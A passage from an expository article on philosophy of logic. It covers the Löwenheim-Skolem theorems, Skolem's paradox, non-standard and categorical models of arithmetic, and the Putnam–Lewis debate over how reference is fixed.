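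Russell replied in a letter of April 1928 that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that his statements were "either false or trivial". Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes the usual view that Russell was conceding defeat. He thinks the word "not" is missing from a remark in the letter about the number of events being finite. He also thinks Russell's theory assumed infinitely many events and so already avoided the problem as Russell understood it. Landini admits that the original typescript shows no sign of a missing word.

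The force of Newman's objection depends on what it means to know only structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. If Russell meant that we can replace every non-logical word in a physical theory with "something or other", our knowledge does amount to a claim about the number of things. If he meant that we know the pattern of relations among objects up to isomorphism, our knowledge is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, draws on Quine to suggest that structural knowledge may be the most we can hope for. Newman thought Russell could rescue the theory by allowing that we directly understand one relation, events happening near each other in space and time, but Russell would then have to give up the claim that we know only structure.

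### Interpretations of different sizes

All the interpretations we have built so far have the same number of objects as the original. A theory can determine how many objects there are if the number is finite. For example, with the sign = we can write a sentence that is true only if the domain contains exactly three things.

We can also force the domain to be infinite. Take the sentences ∀x¬Rxx, ∀x∃y Rxy and the third starting sentence of the toy theory, by which Rxz holds whenever Rxy and Ryz do. If R means "is taller than", everyone is taller than someone, who is taller than someone else, in a chain that never ends. Nobody can appear in the chain twice, because they would then be taller than themselves, so no finite group of people could make all three sentences true.

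But infinite domains come in different sizes, as Georg Cantor showed in the late nineteenth century. Two collections have the same size if we can pair their members one to one. A collection is countable if it is finite or has the same size as the natural numbers, which means that we can arrange its members in a list. The collection of all sets of natural numbers is not countable. Suppose we had a list of all these sets, numbered from 0. Consider the set of every number n that is not a member of the nth set on the list. For every n, this set differs from the nth set on whether n is a member, so it is not on the list.

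The Löwenheim-Skolem theorems concern first-order logic, in which ∀ and ∃ range over the objects in the domain and not over sets of those objects. (Second-order logic also ranges over the sets, and the theorems fail for it under its usual interpretation.) Leopold Löwenheim proved the first version in 1915, and Thoralf Skolem extended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* gives two modern forms. For a language with countably many symbols they are:

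- Downward: a model of infinite size contains a smaller model of any smaller infinite size, and exactly the same sentences are true in both.
- Upward: a theory with an infinite model also has models of every larger infinite size.

Together they imply that if such a theory has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size. Isomorphic models have the same size, so, as Button and Walsh point out, the theory's models cannot all be isomorphic.

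Button's proof of the downward theorem, in the case where the smaller model is countable, builds that model in stages. It starts with a countable collection of objects from the large domain. Whenever something in the large domain satisfies a formula about the objects collected so far, the proof adds one such thing. For example, suppose the large domain is the real numbers, with a symbol for "less than", and we start with 0 and 1. There is a number between them, so we add one, say ½. Then we need numbers between 0 and ½, between ½ and 1, below 0, and above 1. There are only countably many formulas, and only countably many finite groups of objects to apply them to, so each stage adds countably many objects. After infinitely many stages, the collection is still countable. The same sentences are true in it as in the large domain, because it contains an example for every ∃ claim about its members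 that is true in the large domain.

The Löwenheim-Skolem theorems imply that any true theory has a model whose objects are natural numbers. Quine reports that the logician G. D. W. Berry thought only common sense kept us from concluding that everything could be numbers. Quine disagreed, because the proof does not in general supply a proxy function and so does not determine which number replaces which object. The permutation result, by contrast, starts by pairing old objects with new ones and builds the new interpretation from that pairing.

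### Skolem's paradox

The standard axioms of set theory, written as first-order sentences, imply that an uncountable set exists. But if these axioms have a model, they also have a countable model, M. Some object in M must satisfy the formula for "x is uncountable", although M contains only countably many objects that could be its members.

Skolem explained why this is not a contradiction. "x is uncountable" is short for the formula "no function pairs the members of x one to one with natural numbers." When we interpret the formula in M, "no function" means no function among the objects in M. A suitable function exists outside M. The truth value depends on the domain, as it did when we extended a domain of three numbers to all the natural numbers.

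Cantor's argument explains why the function has to be outside M. For simplicity, suppose that the objects in M are real sets, that the membership symbol has its usual meaning, and that M contains every member of any set it contains. The object that serves as "the set of all sets of natural numbers" in M then contains exactly the sets of natural numbers that are in M. If M contained a list of these sets, the axioms would guarantee that M also contained the set of every n that is not in the nth set on the list. That set would have to be on the list, but it differs from every set on the list. In some countable models the membership symbol means something else, and the mismatch may then lie in that symbol instead of the quantifiers.

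Skolem still thought the result was a problem for set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many mathematicians of his time thought axioms define their own subject, so that a "set" is any object in any model of the axioms. On that view nothing is absolutely uncountable, because an object that is uncountable in one model may have only countably many members when seen from outside the model. Not every notion is relative in this way. For example, an object satisfies the formula for "has seventeen members" exactly when seventeen things in the model stand in the model's membership relation to it. Scholars disagree about how far Skolem wanted to take the argument. It has little force against someone who thinks we understand the word "set" independently of the axioms, but that person needs to explain how we do.

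### A number larger than every numeral

First-order sentences leave open a model's structure as well as its size. Even the first-order sentences true of the natural numbers are true in other countable models with a different structure.

Suppose the language of arithmetic contains the name 0, the sign S for "the next number after", and signs for addition, multiplication, identity and "greater than". Its numerals are 0, S0, SS0 and so on, and every natural number has one. The sentences in this language that are true of the natural numbers form a theory as strong as a first-order theory of arithmetic can be. Nobody could write out all of it or even give a mechanical rule for listing it.

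We can now add a new name, k, and infinitely many new sentences: k is greater than 0, k is greater than S0, k is greater than SS0, and so on through all the numerals. If all of these sentences are true, k cannot refer to any natural number. But any finite set of sentences from the enlarged theory contains only finitely many numerals, so the sentences in it are all true if k refers to a natural number larger than the ones those numerals name. If the largest numeral is the one for 1,000, then k can refer to 1,001.

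The compactness theorem for first-order logic guarantees that a theory has a model if every finite part of it does. If a theory had no model, some proof would derive a contradiction from it. Since a proof has finitely many steps, it would use only finitely many of the theory's sentences, and those sentences would have no model either.

The enlarged theory therefore has a model, in which k refers to something greater than the referent of every numeral. If we now drop the name k, the object remains, and every sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value in this model as it has for the natural numbers. Logicians call it a non-standard model of arithmetic. Every natural number except 0 has a predecessor, so the referent of k has one too, and we can keep taking predecessors without ever reaching 0. Every natural number is either even or odd, so either the referent of k or its predecessor has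 a half, which is also greater than every numeral's referent.

The new model is not isomorphic to the natural numbers. An isomorphism would have to match 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on, which would use up all the natural numbers and leave none for the referent of k. The downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem lets us take the new model to be countable, so the two models need not differ in size.

No first-order sentence can exclude the extra objects by saying that every number can be reached from 0 in finitely many steps. Such a sentence would be true of the natural numbers, so it would belong to the theory and also be true in the non-standard model, where the extra objects cannot be reached this way. Mathematical induction does not exclude them either. It says that if 0 has a property, and the next number after any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. In first-order form,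 it applies only to properties that a formula of the language can express. If some formula picked out exactly the referents of the numerals, induction would imply that everything in the model was one of them. The extra objects are not, so no such formula exists.

Compactness also yields the upward theorem, as nLab's *Löwenheim-Skolem theorem* notes. We can add as many new names as we like, even uncountably many, to a theory with an infinite model, along with sentences stating that the names all refer to different things. Any finite number of these sentences can be true in the original model, so by compactness some model makes the theory and all the new sentences true. Its domain has at least as many objects as there are new names.

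### Truth as the only constraint

Each of these theorems concerns what follows from making certain sentences true. Adding more sentences would not rule out the permuted interpretations, because the proof covers every sentence of the language, including those nobody has written yet. If the housemates extended the language and wrote "a lives upstairs" on the chart, we could rearrange the set for "lives upstairs" along with everything else.

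Sher argues that we should have expected this result. Tarski developed his theory of interpretations to study logical consequence. One sentence follows from others if it is true under every interpretation that makes the others true, so a logician has to keep the logical signs fixed and let all the other symbols vary. Sher concludes that this method is the wrong way to find out what non-logical words refer to, because it was designed to ignore their reference. She is right about the method's purpose, but the theorems still rule out one natural answer to the question of reference. Our words can't refer simply to whatever makes our theory true, because too many different interpretations would make it true.

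Quine and Davidson argued for a stronger conclusion, referential indeterminacy, which says that more than one assignment of referents is equally correct given all the relevant facts. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) separates two steps in their argument. Proxy functions show that very different assignments of referents fit the way people use their language, described purely in terms of behaviour. To conclude that reference is indeterminate, Quine and Davidson also had to assume that only such use determines reference. Hilary Putnam likewise needed more than the mathematics when he used the theorems to argue against realism.

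Without an assumption of this kind, an interpretation under which "a" refers to Bob is not correct just because it exists. The housemates may have measured Ann against the kitchen wall before they first wrote "a" on the chart. Measuring her was an action, not a further sentence for an interpretation to make true, and the theorems do not settle whether that action could make "a" refer to Ann.

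## Can a stronger logic single out the intended interpretation?

Non-standard models of arithmetic exist because first-order induction applies only to properties that a formula can express. Second-order logic lifts this restriction. Besides the variables x, y and z, which stand for objects in the domain, it has variables such as X, which stand for sets of those objects, and others for relations and functions. If we write Xy for "y is a member of X", induction becomes a single sentence:

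∀X((X0 & ∀y(Xy → XSy)) → ∀yXy)

By the second-order induction axiom, any set that contains 0 and the next number after each of its members contains everything in the domain. The set of all the numerals' referents meets both conditions, so there is no extra object for the name k to refer to. The axiom applies to this set even though no first-order formula picks it out, because the axiom's variable X ranges over all sets of objects in the domain.

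### Dedekind's theorem

Richard Dedekind published this way of excluding the extra objects in 1888, decades before Skolem built the first non-standard model. In a letter quoted in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (Maddy and Väänänen, 2022), he called such objects "alien intruders". To exclude them, he required a number to belong to every set that contains 0 and the next number after each of its members. He thought it would be circular to require instead that we can reach every number from 0 in finitely many steps, because "finitely many" already depends on the notion of number.

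Two more axioms complete the theory: 0 is not the next number after anything, and different numbers have different next numbers. Dedekind's theorem is that any two models of the theory are isomorphic. Let N and M be two models, and let 0′ and S′ be the zero and the next-number function of M. The proof below uses a construction that Väänänen (2026) describes in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*.

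1. Consider every relation that pairs 0 with 0′ and that, whenever it pairs x with y, also pairs Sx with S′y. Let F pair two objects only if all these relations do. F is then the smallest relation of this kind.
2. F pairs 0 with 0′ and with nothing else. If there were another pair containing 0, we could delete it. Since 0 is not the next number after anything, the remaining pairs would still meet the conditions in step 1, and F would not be the smallest.
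3. Suppose F pairs x with y and with nothing else. Then F pairs Sx with S′y. If there were another pair containing Sx, we could delete it too, because only x has Sx as its next number, and y is the only partner of x.
4. So the set of objects in N with exactly one partner contains 0, and it contains the next number after each of its members. By induction, it contains everything in N.
5. The same argument in the other direction shows that everything in M has exactly one partner in N. F is therefore an isomorphism.

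Logicians call a theory categorical if all its models are isomorphic. Isomorphic models agree on the truth of every sentence, so a categorical theory settles every question that its language can express, even if nobody can find the answer.

Zermelo proved a weaker result for set theory in 1930. Set theorists picture sets as forming in stages, where each stage adds all the sets whose members are already there. Two models of the second-order axioms can differ in how many stages they have, but the one with fewer stages is isomorphic to the early stages of the other. The continuum hypothesis says that every infinite set of real numbers has either the size of the natural numbers or the size of all the real numbers. The usual first-order axioms neither prove nor refute it, but it has the same truth value in every model of the second-order axioms, because the sets it concerns appear at early stages,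 which are isomorphic in all these models.

### Which objects, and which sets?

The permutation argument applies even to categorical theories. Suppose we swap the numbers 0 and 1, so that "0" refers to 1 and S takes us from 1 to 0, from 0 to 2, and from 2 to 3 as before. The swap only permutes the sets of numbers, so ∀X still covers the same sets, and every second-order sentence keeps its truth value. Dedekind's axioms therefore determine how the numbers are arranged but not which object "0" refers to.

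A second difficulty is that step 4 of the proof relies on X ranging over all sets of objects in the domain. In 1950 Leon Henkin described interpretations in which X need not range over all of them. A Henkin model has a domain and a collection of sets, relations and functions on it, and the second-order variables range only over that collection. The collection has to be rich enough to make the axioms of second-order logic true, including the comprehension axioms, by which every formula determines a set. A model is full if its collection contains every set, relation and function on the domain, and Dedekind's theorem is about full models.

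Compactness holds for Henkin models, so some of them contain the extra objects again. If we add the name k to Dedekind's axioms, much as we did to first-order arithmetic, the resulting theory has a Henkin model but, as Väänänen points out, no full model. The Henkin model's collection of sets does not include the set of the numerals' referents. If it did, the induction axiom would be false, because that set meets both of the axiom's conditions but does not contain the referent of k.

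We cannot solve the problem by adding a sentence that says the model is full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) considers a sentence which says that for every set X there is a set Y with the same members. In a Henkin model, both quantifiers range over the same limited collection, so the sentence is true whatever the collection leaves out. Similarly, in Skolem's paradox, whether a set satisfies "uncountable" in a model depends on which functions the model contains.

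Anyone who appeals to Dedekind's theorem to explain how the word "number" gets its interpretation therefore has to explain how "all sets" gets its interpretation. Putnam thought this would require crediting the mind with special powers of "grasping second-order notions". In *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*, Gaifman borrows Edward Nelson's comparison and likens explaining "number" through "all sets" to establishing a person's credibility through a much less credible character witness. The standard axioms of set theory do not even determine how many sets of natural numbers there are. Philosophers often credit Georg Kreisel with using Zermelo's theorem to show that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value, but Maddy and Väänänen point out that Kreisel himself raised the worry about circularity in an endnote.

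Button and Walsh describe the reply that mathematicians must understand something stronger than first-order logic, because they evidently share one conception of the natural numbers and no first-order theory captures it. This may be a good reason to believe that people understand "all sets" in the full sense, but it does not explain how they do.

### Computable addition

Another approach keeps first-order logic and appeals to what people do with numbers. Peano arithmetic is the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for S, addition, multiplication and first-order induction. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that the theory's only countable model with computable operations is the standard one (Hermes and Kirst, *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, 2023). If we give every object in a countable model its own serial number, addition becomes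 a function that takes two serial numbers and gives a third. In a non-standard model, no computer program could calculate this function, however we assign the serial numbers. The same is true of multiplication.

The proof uses the fact that there are infinite lists of yes-or-no questions that no program can answer correctly in every case. Every non-standard model contains an object c that encodes the answers to such a list: c is divisible by 2 if the first answer is yes, by 3 if the second is, by 5 if the third is, and so on through the primes. Suppose a program could add any two objects in the model. To find out whether c is divisible by 5, it could try one object d after another until d + d + d + d + d was either equal to c or smaller than c by 1, 2, 3 or 4. It could do the same for every prime and so answer every question on the list, which is impossible.

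Several philosophers, including Quinon and Zdanowski in *The Intended Model of Arithmetic*, have used the theorem to argue that our practice of calculating fixes the interpretation. People learn to add by following a procedure, so the addition they have in mind must be computable, and only the standard model has computable addition.

Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, reply that a function is computable if a computer could work out each of its values in a finite number of steps. Anyone who doubts we have a definite idea of the natural numbers will also doubt we have a definite idea of "finite". They compare Tennenbaum's theorem with a simpler one, by which a model of Peano arithmetic is standard if each of its objects has only finitely many objects below it. Nobody would expect the simpler theorem to persuade a doubter, and Button and Smith think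 Tennenbaum's would do no better.

Some defenders answer that they mean "computable" in a practical sense, as something people can do with written signs. But in practice people can only add fairly small numbers. To cover larger ones, we have to talk about what people could do in principle, given any finite amount of time, which again relies on the notion of "finite".

Other additions to first-order logic face the same problem. Button and Walsh mention a quantifier for "there are finitely many" and an infinitely long sentence saying that everything is 0, or S0, or SS0, and so on. Either would make arithmetic categorical for someone who already understood "finitely many" or "and so on". *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* (2026) uses rules of inference in place of semantic notions and maintains that these rules do not presuppose what they are supposed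 to justify. Logics of this type usually let us use infinitely many premises, one for each numeral, to infer that every number has a property, and a doubter can ask which numerals those are.

The doubter also needs "finite" to have a definite meaning. The proof that non-standard models exist relies on every proof having finitely many steps, and formulas must be finite too. If "finite" had no definite meaning, it would be unclear what counted as a formula or a proof, and the doubter could no longer state the theorem that prompted the doubt. Gaifman similarly argues that a person who asks why "number" refers to the standard model rather than another has already distinguished the two. Button and Smith think a better version of the challenge accepts model theory for the sake of argument and asks its believers to explain how they refer to one particular model. More mathematics will not provide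 that explanation.

### A proof without models

So far we have treated Dedekind's theorem as a statement in the metalanguage about models of a theory. We can also write a single second-order sentence which says that if two number systems both satisfy the axioms, some function is an isomorphism between them. Väänänen and Wang (2015), in *Internal Categoricity in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, showed that the comprehension axioms are enough to prove this sentence, a result logicians call internal categoricity. The proof needs the relation F and the set of objects with exactly one partner. Formulas define both, so comprehension guarantees that they exist, and the proof still works if other sets are missing.

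The sentence is provable, so it is true in every Henkin model. Any two number systems inside the same Henkin model are therefore isomorphic. But Väänänen points out that number systems from different Henkin models need not be isomorphic, because neither model's quantifiers range over both systems.

The philosopher Charles Parsons used a result of this kind to compare two people, Kurt and Michael, who each do arithmetic with their own words for "number", "zero" and "next". Suppose Kurt suspects that some of Michael's numbers match none of his own. He learns Michael's words and forms the predicate "is matched with one of my numbers". It applies to Michael's zero, and if it applies to one of Michael's numbers, it applies to the next. If Michael accepts induction for this predicate, it applies to all of Michael's numbers, so Kurt's suspicion is false. Then, if they disagree about a sentence of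 arithmetic, one of them must be wrong.

The argument fails if Michael accepts induction only for predicates of his original language. Gaifman thinks that understanding the natural numbers involves an open-ended commitment to induction for any non-vague predicate in any language. Field has questioned what entitles Kurt to assume that Michael has made this commitment. Meadows (2025) points out in *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* that two sets of axioms can have exactly the same consequences even though only one is internally categorical. So Kurt needs to know more than which sentences of arithmetic Michael accepts.

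Button and Walsh stress that the internal theorem is about numbers and does not mention words, so it cannot explain what makes "number" refer to numbers. It helps with the separate question of whether two users' words refer to the same things, but it shows only that their number systems have the same structure, so Kurt's zero may still be a different object from Michael's.

### When is the same structure enough?

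Structuralists reply that mathematics does not need anything more. Benacerraf argued that only the relations among numbers matter for arithmetic. Gaifman counts isomorphic models as a single interpretation and calls the search for what mathematical objects really are "a wild goose chase". Parsons holds that reference to a mathematical object always depends on a background structure. For example, Zermelo's version of the numbers, unlike von Neumann's, identifies 2 with the set whose only member is the set containing the empty set. In plain arithmetic, the question of whether 2 is that set has no answer.

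The reply works well for arithmetic, even when we apply numbers to other things. To count the chairs in a room, we pair them with the numbers from 1 upwards and see where we stop. Any objects arranged in the right order could serve as the numbers, so it makes no difference whether Kurt and Michael count with the same objects.

Categoricity does not single out the intended interpretation of the housemates' height chart. We can make the chart's theory categorical even in first-order logic by adding sentences stating that a, b and c are different, that there is nothing else, and which pairs R holds between. All models of the resulting theory are isomorphic, but one of them still consists of the numbers 9, 4 and 1. Those numbers are no use to someone who reads "Rab" on the chart and wants the taller of the two, Ann, to change a light bulb.

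Putnam imagined a world with exactly as many cats as cherries. A permutation that swaps them makes "cat" refer to cherries. A structuralist can accept any arrangement of the right shape as the numbers, but nobody would accept cherries as cats, or take "Jupiter" to refer to whatever occupies the right place in a pattern. Button and Smith quote Harold Hodes's remark that whatever connects us to Jupiter must be very different from anything that connects us to the number 1. Words for cats and planets need ties to particular objects in a way that "27" does not in arithmetic, but people can at least see cats and planets.

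## Do observation and causation fix what a theory refers to?

People can see cats, point at them and pick them up, so observation ought to rule out an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) was willing to grant this. He imagined that we had a record of every correct observation people could make and accepted only interpretations that agreed with it. He argued that we could still interpret the rest of our science in many ways, some of which would make our best theory true whatever the unobservable part of the world was like.

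### Could a perfect theory be false?

Putnam aimed the argument at a strong form of realism. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, describes it as a combination of three beliefs:

- The world consists mostly of objects that do not depend on our minds, languages or theories.
- Truth involves a correspondence between words and those objects.
- Even an ideal theory might be radically false.

An ideal theory predicts every observation correctly, explains whatever we want it to explain and is simple to use, so no investigation could fault it. The strong realist thinks such a theory could still be false. The particles it describes might not exist, or the world might have begun five minutes ago, in which case the theory would be wrong about nearly all of the past. Many people who call themselves realists do not go this far. Putnam used the name "internal realism" for a view that denies an ideal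 theory could be false.

The strong realist believes that one intended interpretation matches our words with objects in the world, and that some sentences of an ideal theory might be false under that interpretation.

### Building an interpretation around the observations

Putnam began with the set of all things and events that people can observe with their senses, and a list of observation words such as "red", "hard" and "touches". He then supposed that there was a correct record, OP, of which words apply to which observable things. For "touches", OP includes whether each pair of observable things touches. OP may well contain more than anyone could find out.

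OP still leaves a lot open. It covers only observable things, so it has no entry for whether two molecules touch or whether a speck of dust too small to see is black. It also has no entries for words that are not on the list, such as "electron".

The argument then goes as follows:

1. An ideal theory is consistent, and everything in OP follows from it. We can assume that it has a name for each observable thing.
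2. Every consistent theory has a model, by Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. The objects in the model could be numbers.
3. Some of these objects serve as the referents of names for observable things. We can replace each of them with the observable thing itself and adjust the predicates to match, just as we replaced Ann, Bob and Cal with 9, 4 and 1. All the sentences keep their truth values. In the new model the name of a cat refers to that cat, and "touches" holds between exactly those observable things that touch.
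4. The new model therefore agrees with every observation and makes every sentence of the ideal theory true.
5. Only agreement with the observations and with the theory could make an interpretation an intended one.
6. So the new model is an intended interpretation, and so is any other model of this kind. The ideal theory is true under all its intended interpretations, which means that it is true.

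If this is right, the strong realist is wrong to think that an ideal theory might be false.

A small example shows how reinterpreting a theory's words can make its false sentences true. Suppose the ideal theory describes a kind of particle, the ferron, that does not exist. It contains the sentence "Every bar that attracts pins has a ferron inside it", and there are three such bars. "Attracts pins" and "inside" are observation words, so OP settles which bars attract pins and whether a pin is inside a drawer. Choose three atoms in the Moon, one for each bar. Let "ferron" refer to those atoms, and let "inside" hold between each atom and its bar, as well as between the things it normally relates. The sentence is now true. The extra pairs do not conflict with OP, because OP covers "inside" only when both things are observable, and atoms are not. If the theory contains more sentences about ferrons,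 we may have to reinterpret more words.

The unobservable objects in the model from step 2 may be numbers, which have no place in a theory about magnets. Button explains that we can swap them for concrete objects if there are enough of them. He also distinguishes two threats to the realist. If at least one suitable model exists, it is hard to see how an ideal theory could be false, and if there are many, it is also hard to see which one gives the correspondence between our words and the world.

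To narrow the choice, Putnam was willing to include observations that nobody makes but somebody could. People can measure things only to within some margin of error, and he argued that some model agrees with all the facts about what each possible action would probably lead us to observe. A theory that also describes what would have happened in other circumstances needs a word like "would", which he thought we could reinterpret too.

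Putnam used a similar strategy on set theory. In 1938 Gödel introduced the hypothesis that every set is constructible, meaning that a certain step-by-step procedure could define it. He later came to think the hypothesis was false. Putnam proved that for any countable collection of real numbers, the standard axioms of set theory together with this hypothesis have a model that contains the collection. Such a collection can encode the correct value of every measurable quantity at every point in space and time with rational coordinates, so no measurement could count against the hypothesis. If only axioms and measurements fix the interpretation of set theory, and the axioms do not settle whether the hypothesis is true, then it is unclear what Gödel could have meant by calling it false.

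OP assumes that observation words refer to the right observable things. Putnam thought even this was generous. If our evidence consists only of sensations, an interpretation has to get the sensations right, but it can reinterpret "cat" and "dog" as freely as "electron".

### What did Putnam conclude?

Putnam argued that the strong realist is committed to scepticism about meaning, which he thought was absurd. He did not conclude that our words lack definite referents, though Button says that readers often misunderstand this.

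Putnam thought it was a mistake to describe the whole use of a language and then ask for its interpretation, as if something were still missing. He held that if use does not fix the interpretation, nothing can. His alternative drew on the philosopher Michael Dummett and on intuitionism, a school of mathematics that explains meaning through proof. On this account, people understand a language when they have mastered ways of verifying its sentences, without first having to match its words with objects.

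Someone who understands English in this way can simply say that "cat" refers to cats. An interpretation that swaps cats and dogs is not intended, because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. Putnam thought the strong realist could not give this answer. The realist has to say which interpretation of "'cat' refers to cats" is intended, and so faces the same problem in the metalanguage.

One difficulty for Putnam's alternative is that meaning is harder to explain through verification in physics than through proof in mathematics, because scientists verify claims to a greater or lesser degree and later evidence can overturn a verification. The alternative also makes some facts depend partly on people's interests and decisions, which Putnam accepted. Realists have mostly looked instead for something besides theory and observation that could make an interpretation an intended one.

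### Causation as "just more theory"

The interpretation of "ferron" seems like cheating, because the atoms in the Moon had nothing to do with how anybody came to use the word. But cats often cause people to say "cat", so a realist could require an intended interpretation to respect the appropriate causal connections between words and objects. Button thinks that this requirement, if legitimate, greatly weakens Putnam's argument.

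Requiring the right causal connections would not fix the reference of every term. Numbers do not cause anything, so we could still permute the referents of the numerals. It is also hard to specify which causal connections determine reference. Putnam remarked that the main cause of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, but "electron" does not refer to textbooks.

Putnam's main reply applies even to a causal theory without these faults. Suppose we add to the ideal theory the sentence "A word refers to whatever causes people to use it in the appropriate way." The enlarged theory is still consistent, so it still has models that agree with OP. In one of them, "causes" holds between the atoms in the Moon and our uses of "ferron", and "refers" holds between the word "ferron" and those atoms. The new sentence is true in this model too. Putnam called this "just adding more theory". It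 would help only if "causes" already stood for one definite relation, and he thought the realist had no account of how it could.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that Putnam had confused a constraint with a sentence about the constraint. If causation constrains reference, then whatever an intended interpretation assigns to "cat" must really stand in the right causal relation to our uses of the word. Reinterpreting the word "causes" does not satisfy this condition. The atoms in the Moon do not cause anybody to say "ferron", so the constraint excludes them as its referent, whatever sentences our theory contains.

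### A description of everything at once

Lewis traced the trouble to a description theory of reference. He imagined a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name refers to whoever fits the description, and the words in the description already have referents. The detective could introduce two names at once, say for a murderer and an accomplice, by describing how the two people are related to each other and to the crimes.

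If we introduced every word of the language like this, no older words would be left to write the description in. The only remaining requirement would be that our total theory comes out true, and almost any world with enough things in it can meet that requirement in countless ways. Lewis called the view that all words get their reference this way global descriptivism, and noted that Newman's objection to Russell had anticipated the problem. He also pointed out that the theory need not be ideal, since practically every consistent theory would be true if global descriptivism were right.

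Lewis found this incredible and concluded that something else must constrain reference, whether or not we can find out what it is.

Lewis also suggested why the "just more theory" reply seems convincing. Putnam wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If people had to establish every constraint on reference by stipulating it, then each constraint would be something they said or thought, and we could reinterpret it along with the rest of their theory. Lewis denied that reference is entirely up to us in this way. His denial is plausible for ordinary speakers, since a child can use "cat" to refer to cats without having a view on what makes words refer.

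### Who begs the question?

Critics have often accused Putnam of begging the question with the phrase "just more theory". Lewis described the deadlock as a debate in which a challenger asks how words can have definite referents and a respondent names a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words in that answer got their referents. If the respondent repeats the answer, the challenger objects that it assumes what is at issue, and any different answer meets the same question. The respondent is bound to lose the debate but may still have described the right constraint, which would also fix the referents of the words used to describe it.

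Whether the accusation is fair depends on what Putnam was trying to prove. Button stresses that Putnam wanted to reduce the strong realist's position to absurdity. An argument of that kind can use only premises that the opponent accepts, and someone who thinks that causation fixes reference does not accept that causation does so only by making a sentence true. Putnam needed an argument for that claim, so he does beg the question here. Lewis assumed from the outset that an ideal theory could be false, but he was defending that belief against an attempted refutation and was entitled to keep it until the refutation succeeded.

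Lewis also noticed an inconsistency. Putnam thought a realist could escape the argument by crediting the mind with a special power to grasp objects, although he considered such powers unscientific. But if holding a cat does not help us refer to her, because "holds" is one more word to interpret, then grasping her with a mysterious power should not help either, because "grasps" is also a word we have to interpret.

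Button argues that strong realism still leads to scepticism about meaning, because it takes seriously the possibility that even an ideal theory is radically false. An ideal theory would include the best possible account of causation and of how people use words. A strong realist who thinks all of this might be mistaken can hardly use it to justify confidence that "cat" refers to cats. They can insist, as Lewis did, that some constraint must fix reference, but they cannot be sure what it is. Someone with a more modest view can rely on what we know about cats and the people who talk about them.

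### Natural properties

Lewis did not rely on a causal constraint. He thought that causal theories are right about some words and wrong about others, and that where they are right, the speakers' own descriptions mention causes. For example, people may think of beech trees as whatever is the source of their uses of "beech tree". Such a description is part of the speakers' theory, so Lewis needed a constraint from outside it, and he adapted one from the philosopher G. H. Merrill.

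A year earlier, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) had used "property" for any class of things. In that sense, our three atoms in the Moon share a property that nothing else has. Most classes are as arbitrary as this one, but Lewis thought that the members of a few really are alike. He called these classes natural and proposed that they are more eligible than others to be the referents of our words.

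Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis thought the most natural properties are fundamental physical ones, such as mass and charge. The longer it takes to define another property in terms of these, the less natural it is. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, and the class of green things is less natural than either. The class of grue things is less natural still. (In the usual version, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.) A definition of "cat" in terms of fundamental physics would be very long, but a definition of a random collection of objects would be far longer.

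According to Lewis, the intended interpretation is the one that best balances the truth of our theory against the eligibility of the referents. The balance can favour an unnatural referent if there is good reason for it, as when philosophers use the word "grue".

We can make the ferron theory true only by assigning very unnatural referents to "ferron" and "inside". On this proposal, if no reasonably natural class would do, the best interpretation may make some of the theory's sentences false. Schwarz stresses that Lewis wanted to answer Putnam's claim that our total theory could not be false. Natural properties explain how it could be false, but this explanation is not a complete account of what each word refers to, and Lewis himself expected some indeterminacy to remain.

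The proposal can also deal with the seating plan from the permutation argument. The rearranged R compared the heights of people's right-hand neighbours. "Is taller than" is simpler and so more eligible. Once R has that meaning, only Ann, Bob and Cal, in that order, make the starting sentences true. But naturalness does much less to exclude the numbers 9, 4 and 1, because "is greater than" is not an arbitrary relation. A causal constraint would exclude them at once.

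Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that someone who takes physics at face value should accept the distinction between elite classes and others. Button worries more specifically that two quite different sets of properties might each be enough to describe the world completely, and it is unclear what would make one set more natural than the other. If nothing did, there might be no single best interpretation even of our best theory.

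### Does naturalness work from outside?

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, agrees that naturalness often matters to reference but doubts that it works independently of what speakers think. "Gold" refers to a chemical element, which is a more natural class than one that also includes fool's gold. But when people learned how the two substances differ, they judged for themselves that fool's gold is not gold. Naturalness seems to matter more to what "mass" refers to than to what "weight" refers to, and it hardly matters for "Canberra". This matches how speakers think of these things. So naturalness may matter because it is part of what speakers have in mind, much as Lewis said about causation.

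If naturalness could override the judgments of well-informed and thoughtful speakers, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, since a rectangle is simpler than the shape on the map, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers finds this unbelievable. But if naturalness never overrides such judgments, it adds little as an external constraint on reference. It might only have to fix the referent of the word "natural", and the speakers' own descriptions could then settle the rest. He thinks causal theories face the same dilemma.

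This does not help Putnam. We can reinterpret speakers' judgments along with the rest of their theory, so judgments alone cannot fix reference. Chalmers accepts that some constraint must come from outside. His main candidates are people's acquaintance with their own conscious experience and a concept's role in reasoning. He thinks the first suits concepts such as colour and the second suits logic and mathematics.

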